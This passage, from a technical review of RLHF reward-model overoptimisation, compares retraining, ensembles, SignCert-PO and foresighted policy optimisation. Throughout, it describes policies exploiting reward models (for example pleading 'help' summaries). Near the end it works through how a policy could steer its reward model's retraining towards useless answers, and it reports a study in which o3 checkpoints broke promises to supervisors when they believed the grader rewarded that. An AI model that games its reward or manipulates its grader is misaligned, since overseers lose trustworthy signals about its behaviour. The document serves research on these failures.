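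For language models, retraining after every policy update would take too much computation, so the researchers retrained after every 100,000 outputs. Each time, they also reset the value network and measured the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one, reasoning that the retrained reward model should be accurate near it.

A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries for the main experiment and also scored the results. The table shows how often it scored each policy's outputs higher than the dataset's reference answers. The chat prompts came from the AlpacaFarm instruction collection, with the longest examples removed.

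| Policy and task | Before preference training | DPO | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With reweighting, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
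| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the other rows comes from a single run. On the task in the first row, the method also beat a rival that generates labels for new outputs by preferring the meaning most common among the policy's answers (57.1 per cent). When GPT-4.1 Nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent. Training took 19 per cent longer than with ordinary PPO.

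These gains are large, but importance weighting may not have caused most of them. Exact weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raised each one to the power 0.001 to reduce the variation. Before this step, they also used a version of the weight that can't exceed 10, so no final weight could exceed 1.0023. A comparison that had become exp(100) times less likely still had a weight of about 0.9. The weighting therefore changed the reward model's training data very little.

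A set of single runs with the smallest Pythia model gives an idea of where the improvement came from:

| Change to ordinary PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 59.6% |
| Reset the value network | 60.0% |
| Measure the KL penalty from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the starting point of the KL penalty produced about two thirds of the gain without any change to the reward model. Lowering the penalty's coefficient also helped, but less than the full method. That leaves about four points for the retrained reward model, which is not much more than the typical difference of two or three points between separate runs of the main experiment. Even those four points may not come from the weights, because retraining also changes the reward model's accidental errors, which could stop a policy from exploiting the old ones. Retraining with every weight set to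 1 would separate the two explanations, but the published comparisons don't include that test.

### A reward model that reads the policy's hidden vectors

Retraining a whole reward model takes time even without new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a faster method, R2M, which updates only a small part of the reward model after every step of policy training. R2M also gives the reward model a new input, the hidden vectors that the policy computes for each token of the prompt and answer.

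The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the program stores the vectors from the policy's last layer. The reward model reads each answer as usual and produces its own last hidden vector. An added attention layer uses that vector to pick out relevant information from the policy's vectors. The reward head scores a weighted mixture of the reward model's original vector and the attention layer's output. At first the original vector has all the weight, and the output's share gradually increases.

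After each policy update, the program treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group as the winner and loser of a comparison. It trains the attention layer and the reward head on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and leaves the rest of the reward model frozen. A second term in the loss favours groups in which one answer stands out, because answers to the same prompt tend to become alike late in training and get nearly equal scores.

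The researchers tested R2M mainly on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's own answers. They measured the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. With the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO, R2M raised this rate from 28.4 to 34.5 per cent for Llama 3 8B, and from 21.9 to 24.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 3B. When summarizing Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had a win rate of 81.6 per cent with R2M, up from 75.3 per cent.

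The policy's hidden vectors seem to matter. When the team replaced them with random noise, Llama's win rate fell to 25.4 per cent, below that of ordinary RLOO. Training only the reward head on the self-made comparisons, without the vectors, gave 31.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. On summaries, that version reached 66.9 per cent, which is worse than leaving the reward model unchanged.

R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on a separate test set from 72.3 per cent to 77.4 per cent with Qwen and 78.6 per cent with Llama. Because that test uses a fixed collection of answers, the gains are evidence that the reward model improved in general, but little evidence of how well it kept up with the changing policy.

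A hidden vector may help the reward model recognise an unfamiliar kind of answer, but it doesn't show whether people would like that answer. R2M still takes its labels from the reward model's own scores. In the cooking example, the 400-word answer would score highest in its group, so R2M would label it the winner and train the reward model to prefer it more strongly. Retraining can therefore reinforce the reward model's errors even when the policy's vectors are up to date.

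### Training the policy and the reward model in turn

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume that training has improved the policy, so its new answer to a prompt should be better than its old one. They use each such pair as a comparison for correcting the reward model, without anyone judging the answers.

In each round, the policy writes five answers per prompt, the current reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The program saves several versions of the policy during training and keeps the one that beats the previous policy most often according to the reward model. The old and new policies then answer a separate set of prompts, and the program marks the new policy's answer as the winner in each pair. It discards a pair if the old reward model scores the new policy's answer more than one standard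 deviation below the old policy's. The reward model then trains on the remaining pairs and some earlier comparisons that the original reward model had labelled.

Shi and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the policy and another 8-billion-parameter model as the reward model. They divided about 60,000 prompts into three parts, two for training the policy and one for updating the reward model. The table compares the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with that of a policy trained by repeated DPO with a fixed reward model.

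| Rounds of policy training | Fixed reward model | Mutual-Taught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 33.6% | 38.4% |
| 2 | 43.4% | 54.1% |
| 3 | 47.2% | Not run |

The updated reward model can't explain the whole lead, because Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead after one round, when both methods had used the same reward model. Selecting the best saved policy and using a different learning rate may account for that early lead. The lead grew to 10.7 points after the reward model was updated, so the update probably helped. The researchers also used the updated reward model to train a Mistral model, which reached a win rate of 46.8 per cent, compared with 42.0 per cent with the original reward model.

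On the first version of RewardBench, the reward model's average score rose from 84.7 to 87.0. All of the net improvement came from reasoning, where the score rose from 86.4 to 95.7. The changes in the chat categories cancelled out, and the safety score was the same at the end as at the start. The policy's accuracy on school maths nevertheless fell from 75.2 to 70.7 per cent. Repeated DPO with the fixed reward model lowered accuracy slightly more, to 69.7 per cent. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to training prompts that contain little mathematics.

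The assumption that newer answers are better is least likely to hold when the policy has begun to exploit the reward model. If the old policy wrote the 80-word cooking answer and the new one wrote the 400-word answer, the program would mark the long answer as the winner. The filter wouldn't remove the pair, because the old reward model also scores the long answer higher.

The assumption failed in one of Shi and colleagues' own tests, which split the policy's training prompts into four smaller rounds. In the fourth round, the reward model preferred the new policy's answers on 57.7 per cent of prompts, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 44.9 to 40.3 per cent. They therefore stop training when the reward model's preference for the new policy falls below 60 per cent. That rule would have caught this failure, but they tested it on only one such run. If a policy exploited the reward model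 more effectively, the reward model would prefer its answers more often and the policy would pass the check.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to leave the reward model fixed and rely on it less when it might be wrong. Christiano and colleagues had averaged the scores of three reward models in 2017. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared averaging with two more cautious rules. One uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

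score = mean − λ × variance.

The table applies all three rules to invented scores from five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar answer | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Unfamiliar answer, one low score | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Unfamiliar answer, shared error | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

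Averaging ranks the unfamiliar answer in the second row above the familiar one, while both cautious rules rank it below. None of the rules helps in the last row, because all five reward models make the same mistake.

Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of five much smaller reward models, most often with 44 million parameters each. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the results. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to simulate disagreement among people.

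With best-of-n sampling, neither cautious rule showed overoptimisation up to 12,500 samples per prompt, while averaging did when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only with a KL penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2 and lost much of its performance.

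Coste and colleagues trained all five reward models on the same comparisons and changed only the random starting values of the reward head and the order of the data, so the models could easily share errors, like the two in Anthropic's divided-data test. Jacob Eisenstein and others found in 2024 that policies still exploit a misleading feature when every reward model in an ensemble rewards it, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026). Eisenstein's team concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

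Ono's team saw a much worse failure in its own tests. A policy trained to summarise Reddit posts with a three-member ensemble beat the reference summaries only 6.1 per cent of the time, down from 15.7 per cent before reinforcement learning. Larger reward models didn't help. One of the policy's summaries begins sensibly and then keeps repeating the word "help", much like the begging summaries of 2020. All three reward models had probably learned to reward pleas for help. Coste and colleagues found that three members worked noticeably worse than four or five, so the three-member ensemble was not the strongest version of the method. The same kind of ensemble did better than ordinary training on both sets of chat tests.

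### Updates that a small error could reverse

Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. It works with algorithms such as GRPO and defines an answer's advantage as its score minus its group's average. An error in the size of the advantage makes the update too large or too small, but if the sign is wrong, the update makes a bad answer more likely or a good one less likely.

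The method asks how much the reward head would have to change before the sign flipped. The head multiplies the hidden vector h of each answer by its weights w, so the advantage of answer j is w · (h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average vector. Changing the weights by a vector of length ε can change the advantage by at most ε times the length of h_j − h̄. The smallest change that flips the sign is therefore

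Δ_j = |advantage of j| / length of (h_j − h̄).

SignCert-PO then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, which gives the least favourable value that any change of length ε could produce. Suppose two answers both score 0.6 above their group's average, and their hidden vectors lie 3 and 12 units from the average vector, so their values of Δ are 0.2 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first answer's advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the second's becomes −0.6. Training then makes the second answer less likely, even though the reward model scored it above average. The program sets ε so that a fixed share of the updates in each batch reverse in this way. In the main test with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the best share was 40 per cent.

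A gold reward model judged the smaller policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the larger ones. The table shows how often the judge preferred the policy's outputs to the reference answers.

| Policy and task | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
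| Qwen 2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, chat | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On the smallest policy, ordinary training peaked at 55.8 per cent before collapsing to 21.0, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1. Most of SignCert-PO's advantage therefore came from preventing the collapse, and a developer who knew when to stop ordinary training could have had much of the same benefit. On summaries with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a rival method that keeps the policy's outputs close to what the original policy might have written did much better, at 78.3 per cent.

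Combining SignCert-PO with Ackermann's retrained reward models gave 62.3 per cent on the first task, compared with 57.6 for retraining alone and 60.0 for SignCert-PO alone. The two runs with retraining used a single random seed, so the order of the three results is uncertain.

The sign of an answer's advantage can be hard to flip and still be wrong. The 400-word cooking answer scores 12.8 points more than the 80-word one, so the sign of its advantage would look safe unless its hidden vector were also very unusual. Ono and colleagues found that the answers that lost the most weight were mainly those with small advantages, on which the reward model had no clear preference. A simpler version that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3 per cent on the first task. The method therefore seems to work mostly by reducing the weight of near-ties, and it could miss a large, confident error.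 This may be why it still needed a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

### Whether new labels are still necessary

The three methods that update the reward model can train it without new human labels, which their developers describe as an advantage. New labels may still help.

Two groups of readers could agree about every cooking answer of up to 80 words but disagree about a 400-word answer with the history of the dish, which one group would enjoy and the other would hate. Comparisons of answers between 20 and 80 words would look the same for both groups. A method that starts from those comparisons and collects no new labels would train the same policy for both, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. Importance weights, hidden vectors and disagreement between reward models can't distinguish the groups, because developers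 calculate them from the same models and labels.

These methods can still produce better guesses about the new outputs. Language models learn a lot about people's tastes from ordinary text, and guesses based on that knowledge may often be right. When the old data include enough outputs like the new ones, reweighting can rely on human labels for those similar outputs rather than on a guess. A developer could reasonably use any of these methods to keep a batch of labels useful for longer.

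It is hard to say how much longer, because the main tests of all five methods used other models as judges. A gold reward model's preferences may be easier to predict than people's, since it is a language model with a reward head, like the reward models that imitate it. Ono's team also checked its summaries with Gemma 3, a model unrelated to the others in the experiment. With Gemma 3 as the judge, SignCert-PO's win rate fell to 43.7 per cent, still well above the 13.3 per cent for ordinary training. This makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned one judge's quirks, though two language models can share the same bias.

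The sample summaries are a reason to want human judges. In Ackermann's experiment, the reweighted policy's summary of a post about a dog that ate some chocolate ends with "Any advice appreciated", and the gold model scored it higher than the human-written summary (−7.06 against −12.7). A sample summary from SignCert-PO ends with "Help!" The writers of both posts did want advice, so the endings aren't false. But reward models overvalued this kind of ending in 2020, and a gold reward model may too.

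Choosing a method's settings can also require new labels. Ono and colleagues chose theirs by the judge's win rate on the evaluation prompts, so the judge had already assessed outputs from the trained policies. On the smallest policy, the final win rate rose from 20 to 60 per cent when the share of updates reversed rose from 10 to 40 per cent. A developer without a gold model would need people to compare the new outputs to find the right setting, and those comparisons could also train the reward model.

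The most useful experiment would compare each method with collecting a modest number of new labels, but none of the five papers reports this comparison. A gold model could quickly label 5,000 of the current policy's outputs for it. Coste and colleagues raise, but do not answer, the related question of whether ensembles still help when developers regularly retrain the reward model on new human labels.

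## A 2026 analysis of retraining that reinforces the reward model's errors

When a developer keeps retraining the reward model on new comparisons of the policy's outputs, as Anthropic and Meta did about once a week, those outputs affect both the policy's current scores and what the next reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that ordinary RLHF ignores the second effect. According to them, this can lead to "alignment collapse", in which the policy drifts towards poor outputs with high scores even though new labels arrive in every round, because retraining on those outputs reinforces the reward model's errors.

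Gao's formula instead predicts that each new round of labels will improve the result. The new analysis identifies a gap in the usual training objective, but its experiments are weak evidence that language models collapse in this way.

### A game in which the policy moves first

Gauthier and colleagues treat retraining as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader acts first and a follower responds. The policy leads by producing outputs, which people label, and the reward model follows by fitting those labels as closely as possible. Jacob Makar-Limanov and others described RLHF as this game in 2024 but did not work out what this implies for the policy's gradient, the direction in which training should change the policy's parameters.

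Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the policy's average score minus its KL penalty, and φ\*(θ) is the setting of φ that best fits the labels on the outputs of policy θ. Ordinary training holds φ fixed while it improves J, then retrains the reward model afterwards. A leader that took the retraining into account would instead maximise

F(θ) = J(θ, φ\*(θ)).

In this expression θ appears twice, so the chain rule gives a gradient with two parts:

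dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ\*/dθ).

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which measures how J changes if the policy changes and the reward model stays fixed. The second part, which ordinary RLHF leaves out, is the steering term. It multiplies the effect of the policy on the retrained reward model by the effect of that reward model on the policy's average score.

### The effective reward

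To see what the steering term does to a single output, Gauthier and colleagues use the influence function, a tool from statistics. It describes how the best-fitting parameters would shift if one output counted slightly more in the training data:

I(x, y) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(x, y).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on that output, and a small step against it would improve the fit to that output's label. The matrix H describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the shift small in directions that the rest of the data already constrain tightly.

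Let ḡ be the direction in which a change to the reward model's parameters would raise the policy's average score fastest. Including the steering term is then equivalent to ordinary training with the effective reward

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y).

An output's effective reward is its current score plus the amount by which labelling it would change the policy's average score after retraining. If an answer scores 2.0 and labelling it would lower that average by 0.5, its effective reward is 1.5.

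The sign of the second effect is easiest to see when people rate outputs directly and the reward model minimises the squared error. If U is the rating that people would give an output, then

ḡ · I = −(r − U) × (ḡ · H⁻¹∇r).

The last bracket measures how far a rise in this output's score would carry over to the policy's other outputs. When the bracket is positive, an output that the reward model overrates loses effective reward, because labelling it will lower scores, and an underrated output gains effective reward. For comparisons, r − U becomes the predicted chance that the output wins minus the true chance. If the model predicts 0.95 and people would choose the output 60 per cent of the time, the error is 0.35.

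### A toy example that ends in collapse

In the paper's simplest example, each output is a list of 50 numbers, and there is no language model. The best output has a 2 in each of the first three places and zeros elsewhere. Its true quality is 10, and quality falls quickly as outputs move away from it. The reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Its weights start at 1 for the first three numbers, which are the useful ones, and at small random values for the others. To draw the policy's path in two dimensions, the researchers plot the overall size of the useful numbers against the overall size of the useless ones.

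In each of 300 rounds, the policy takes one step to increase its score minus a penalty on large numbers, which stands in for the KL penalty. The reward model then receives the true quality of the new output and takes one step towards predicting it. With ordinary training, the useless numbers keep growing. The predicted reward is high, but the true quality drops, and the policy ends away from the best output.

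Accurate labels don't prevent this, because a label gives only one score for the whole output, and the reward model adjusts each weight in proportion to the corresponding number in that output. Gauthier and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which the policy finds its best response w/β in every round, where w is the list of weights and β sets the penalty on large numbers. The output is then always proportional to the weights, so each update multiplies all the weights by the same factor. If a useless number starts with a tenth of the weight of a useful one, that ratio stays the same however many labels are collected.

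Under some conditions on the settings, the researchers prove that this process settles past the best point in that direction. Their equation for the resting point also shows that the reward model's score for the policy's output equals the true quality, apart from a small effect of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. A developer who tested the reward model on the policy's current outputs would therefore find almost no error. The harmful errors are in its scores for outputs that the policy never produces, so no label corrects them.

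The example exaggerates this problem because its policy writes only one output per round. A language model writes varied answers to the same prompt, and comparisons between them can show which features people like. Reinforcement learning tends to make the answers more alike, which makes the problem worse.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering term back to the policy's objective, multiplied by a coefficient γ. Computing this term exactly is impractical because H has a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model. With a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries.

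Gauthier and colleagues therefore make three simplifications. They replace H with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. They replace ḡ, an average over all the policy's outputs, with the gradient of the score of the output in question. And they use the current reward model instead of a fully retrained one. With squared error, this leaves

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²,

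where ‖∇r‖² is the squared length of the score's gradient and measures how easily training can change that score. Up to the learning rate, the expression is the change in an output's own score after one training step on its label. An earlier method called TracIn estimates the influence of training examples in the same way.

Suppose the reward model scores an answer 3, people would rate it 1, ‖∇r‖² is 4 and γ is 0.1. The reward model's error is 2, so the adjustment is −0.1 × 2 × 4 = −0.8 and the policy gets a reward of 2.2. If people would rate the answer 5 instead, the adjustment is +0.8 and the policy gets 3.8.

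With this adjustment, the path in the toy example reaches the best output. This result is less impressive because the adjustment contains U, the true quality, which the policy isn't supposed to have access to. At the best output, ‖∇r‖² is 12, so with the paper's γ of 0.1 the policy's objective contains 1.2 times the true quality and −0.2 times the reward model's score, which means the policy is trained mostly on the true quality near that output.

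A developer doesn't know U for an unlabelled output, so the first version of the paper, from May 2026, dropped r − U and penalised every output whose score training could easily change. This helped in the toy example, but the policy no longer reached the best output. The revised version, from November, has a lookahead correction that estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If that update reduced a candidate answer's lead over a reference answer, the lead was probably too large before, so the policy gets less reward for the candidate.

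### The experiment with Llama 3.2

The language-model test started from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. A frozen copy of the same model replaced the human labellers. Each answer's score was 5 minus the copy's average loss per token, so more probable text scored higher. The logistic function converted the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer was preferred. An answer with a loss of 1 per token would therefore be preferred to one with a loss of 2 about 73 per cent of the time.

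Training ran for 500 rounds of one prompt each. In each round, the frozen model wrote a reference answer and the policy wrote eight candidates of up to 32 tokens. The program picked one candidate, trained the policy to imitate it, and trained the reward model on the comparison between that candidate and the reference answer. Reward model training changed only the reward head. Both networks accumulated gradients over four prompts before each update.

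The researchers compared three ways of picking the candidate. Ordinary training picked the one with the highest score. "Relaxed" FPO adjusted the scores with the labelling model's true preferences, and lookahead FPO adjusted them with its own estimates. The trained policies then answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common false beliefs. Another model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, compared their answers with the policies' identities hidden.

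| Comparison | First policy won | Second policy won | Ties | First policy's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version clearly performed better than ordinary training, but it used the labelling model's preferences for all eight candidates in every round, or 4,000 in total, while ordinary training used only the 500 for the candidates it picked. Training an ordinary reward model on all 4,000 would have been a fairer comparison.

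Those preferences also favoured text that the starting policy would probably have written, since the labelling model was a copy of it. Using them to pick candidates may simply have kept the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. Some of the wins may also come from caution. The judge was instructed to penalise confident false statements, and the policy trained with relaxed FPO declines to answer in several of the paper's samples. Asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the ordinary policy correctly said that none do, while the relaxed one said it couldn't provide information.

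Only the lookahead version could work without extra labels. Its estimates had the right sign for about 93 per cent of candidates, and it changed the choice of candidate in 224 of the 500 rounds. But its lead over ordinary training is small. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Each method also had only one training run, so the result could reflect differences between runs. In the May version, with a different judge, the simpler penalty beat ordinary training by 140 wins to 135.

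A win over the ordinary policy doesn't show that ordinary training made that policy worse. All three policies scored about 49 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so there was no general loss of ability that needed preventing. Apart from the judging, the experiment ran on a laptop in about ten hours, and Gauthier and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

### A unique best reward model

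The derivation assumes that exactly one setting of the reward model's parameters fits the labels best. A bowl-shaped loss with one lowest point guarantees this. A neural network can usually fit the same labels equally well with many parameter settings, and the one that training reaches depends on where it started, so φ\*(θ) is not well defined. In a second experiment, the researchers used a small neural network as the reward model and found that its loss did not have the required shape at any checkpoint. The Llama experiment avoids most of this difficulty because the Bradley–Terry loss has no separate low points when only a linear head is trained.

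The steering term also assumes that the reward model has fully adjusted to the policy's outputs. This assumption fits batch labelling reasonably well, because developers train each new reward model fully before using it. It fits the paper's toy example and Llama test less well, where the reward model takes a single small step at a time and may be far from the best fit when the policy changes again.

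The neural network experiment provides the clearest evidence of when collapse occurs. Outputs were lists of ten numbers, the reward model had two layers of 32 units, and training ran for 4,000 rounds. The ordinary policy approached the best output and then drifted away. Gauthier and colleagues varied the reward model's size and found that collapse was most likely when it was too small to represent the true preferences.

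The equations may explain this. If a reward model can match people's ratings on every output the policy writes, r − U is zero for all of them and the steering term disappears. A model that is too small to match them all can't correct every error at once, so labels that improve its scores for one kind of output can worsen its scores for another. Ackermann and colleagues' importance weights are also based on the idea that no single reward model fits every policy's outputs. But the weights determine which errors to reduce for the current policy, while FPO changes which outputs the policy writes.

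### Correcting the reward model or manipulating it

A policy that takes its influence into account could avoid outputs that the reward model overrates, or it could produce outputs whose labels will make the next reward model give higher scores. Gauthier and colleagues expect the first. They argue that such a policy keeps to outputs that the reward model scores reliably, which keeps errors from growing but doesn't correct them. They acknowledge, however, that a higher value of the objective doesn't imply better outputs.

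The objective F contains the retrained reward model's scores, and people's ratings affect it only by changing those scores. Whether the steering term discourages an overrated output therefore depends on the sign of the bracket ḡ · H⁻¹∇r. If the bracket is negative, lowering this output's score raises the policy's average score, so the steering term rewards the policy for writing more of an output that people dislike.

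This can happen with a reward model that has just one weight, φ, and scores long cooking answers φ and short ones −φ. Suppose people rate the policy's long answers 0.5 and its short ones, which are useless, −3. If 10 per cent of the answers are short, the best fit is φ = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75. H is then 1 and ḡ is 0.8, which gives these effective rewards:

| Answer | Score | People's rating | Steering term | Effective reward |
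|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| Short and useless | −0.75 | −3 | +1.8 | 1.05 |

The useless answer now earns more than the long one because people's low ratings of it train the reward model to favour length, which raises the scores of all the long answers. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises F writes useless answers 15 per cent of the time. Its average score is 0.61, compared with 0.50 if it wrote only long answers, as it would after ordinary training, but people's average rating falls from 0.5 to about −0.03.

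This example has a unique best reward model and full retraining, so it meets the paper's main assumptions. The exact steering term can therefore reward manipulation even when those assumptions hold. The approximation doesn't do so here because it includes only an output's effect on its own score. The useless answer is overrated by 2.25, so that answer would lose reward. The approximation seems safer than the exact term, which is a reason to check what more exact versions reward before pursuing them.

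None of this requires the policy to represent how it is graded, but reinforcement learning may produce such a representation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies of each on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, an automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the two preferences were reversed. The copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if the grader in its documents rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Reinforcement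 learning had apparently made the model more responsive to its beliefs about what the grader rewards. However, the graders in the documents were programs that score code, not reward heads trained on human preferences, and the study did not test whether the model would try to change a grader.

### Evidence that retraining helps

Gauthier and colleagues write that leaving out the steering term "inevitably" leads to collapse. In an earlier experiment without that term, reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that repeated retraining usually helped. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters over four rounds, using labels from a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They ran almost every setting with eight different random seeds.

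Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round, and the gold score rose. The gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The reward models trained to imitate the gold model had only 70 or 160 million parameters, so a reward model can be far smaller than its labeller and still benefit from retraining.

How the developer reuses data and policies may explain much of the difference. Wolf and colleagues got by far the best results when they trained each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. In their main experiments, Gauthier and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest output in the toy example and the latest 50 in the neural-network experiment. They also continued training from the reward model's previous parameters, whereas Wolf and colleagues started each reward model from the same base.

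The policy's starting point mattered too. Restarting from the original supervised policy each round was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started from an earlier round's policy often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. This gives some support to the concern about feedback loops, since new labels did not always undo what a policy had learned from an earlier reward model's errors.

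Anthropic's 2022 procedure kept every comparison and restarted the policy in each round. For developers with the resources to do the same, this is a better-tested defence against collapse than FPO.
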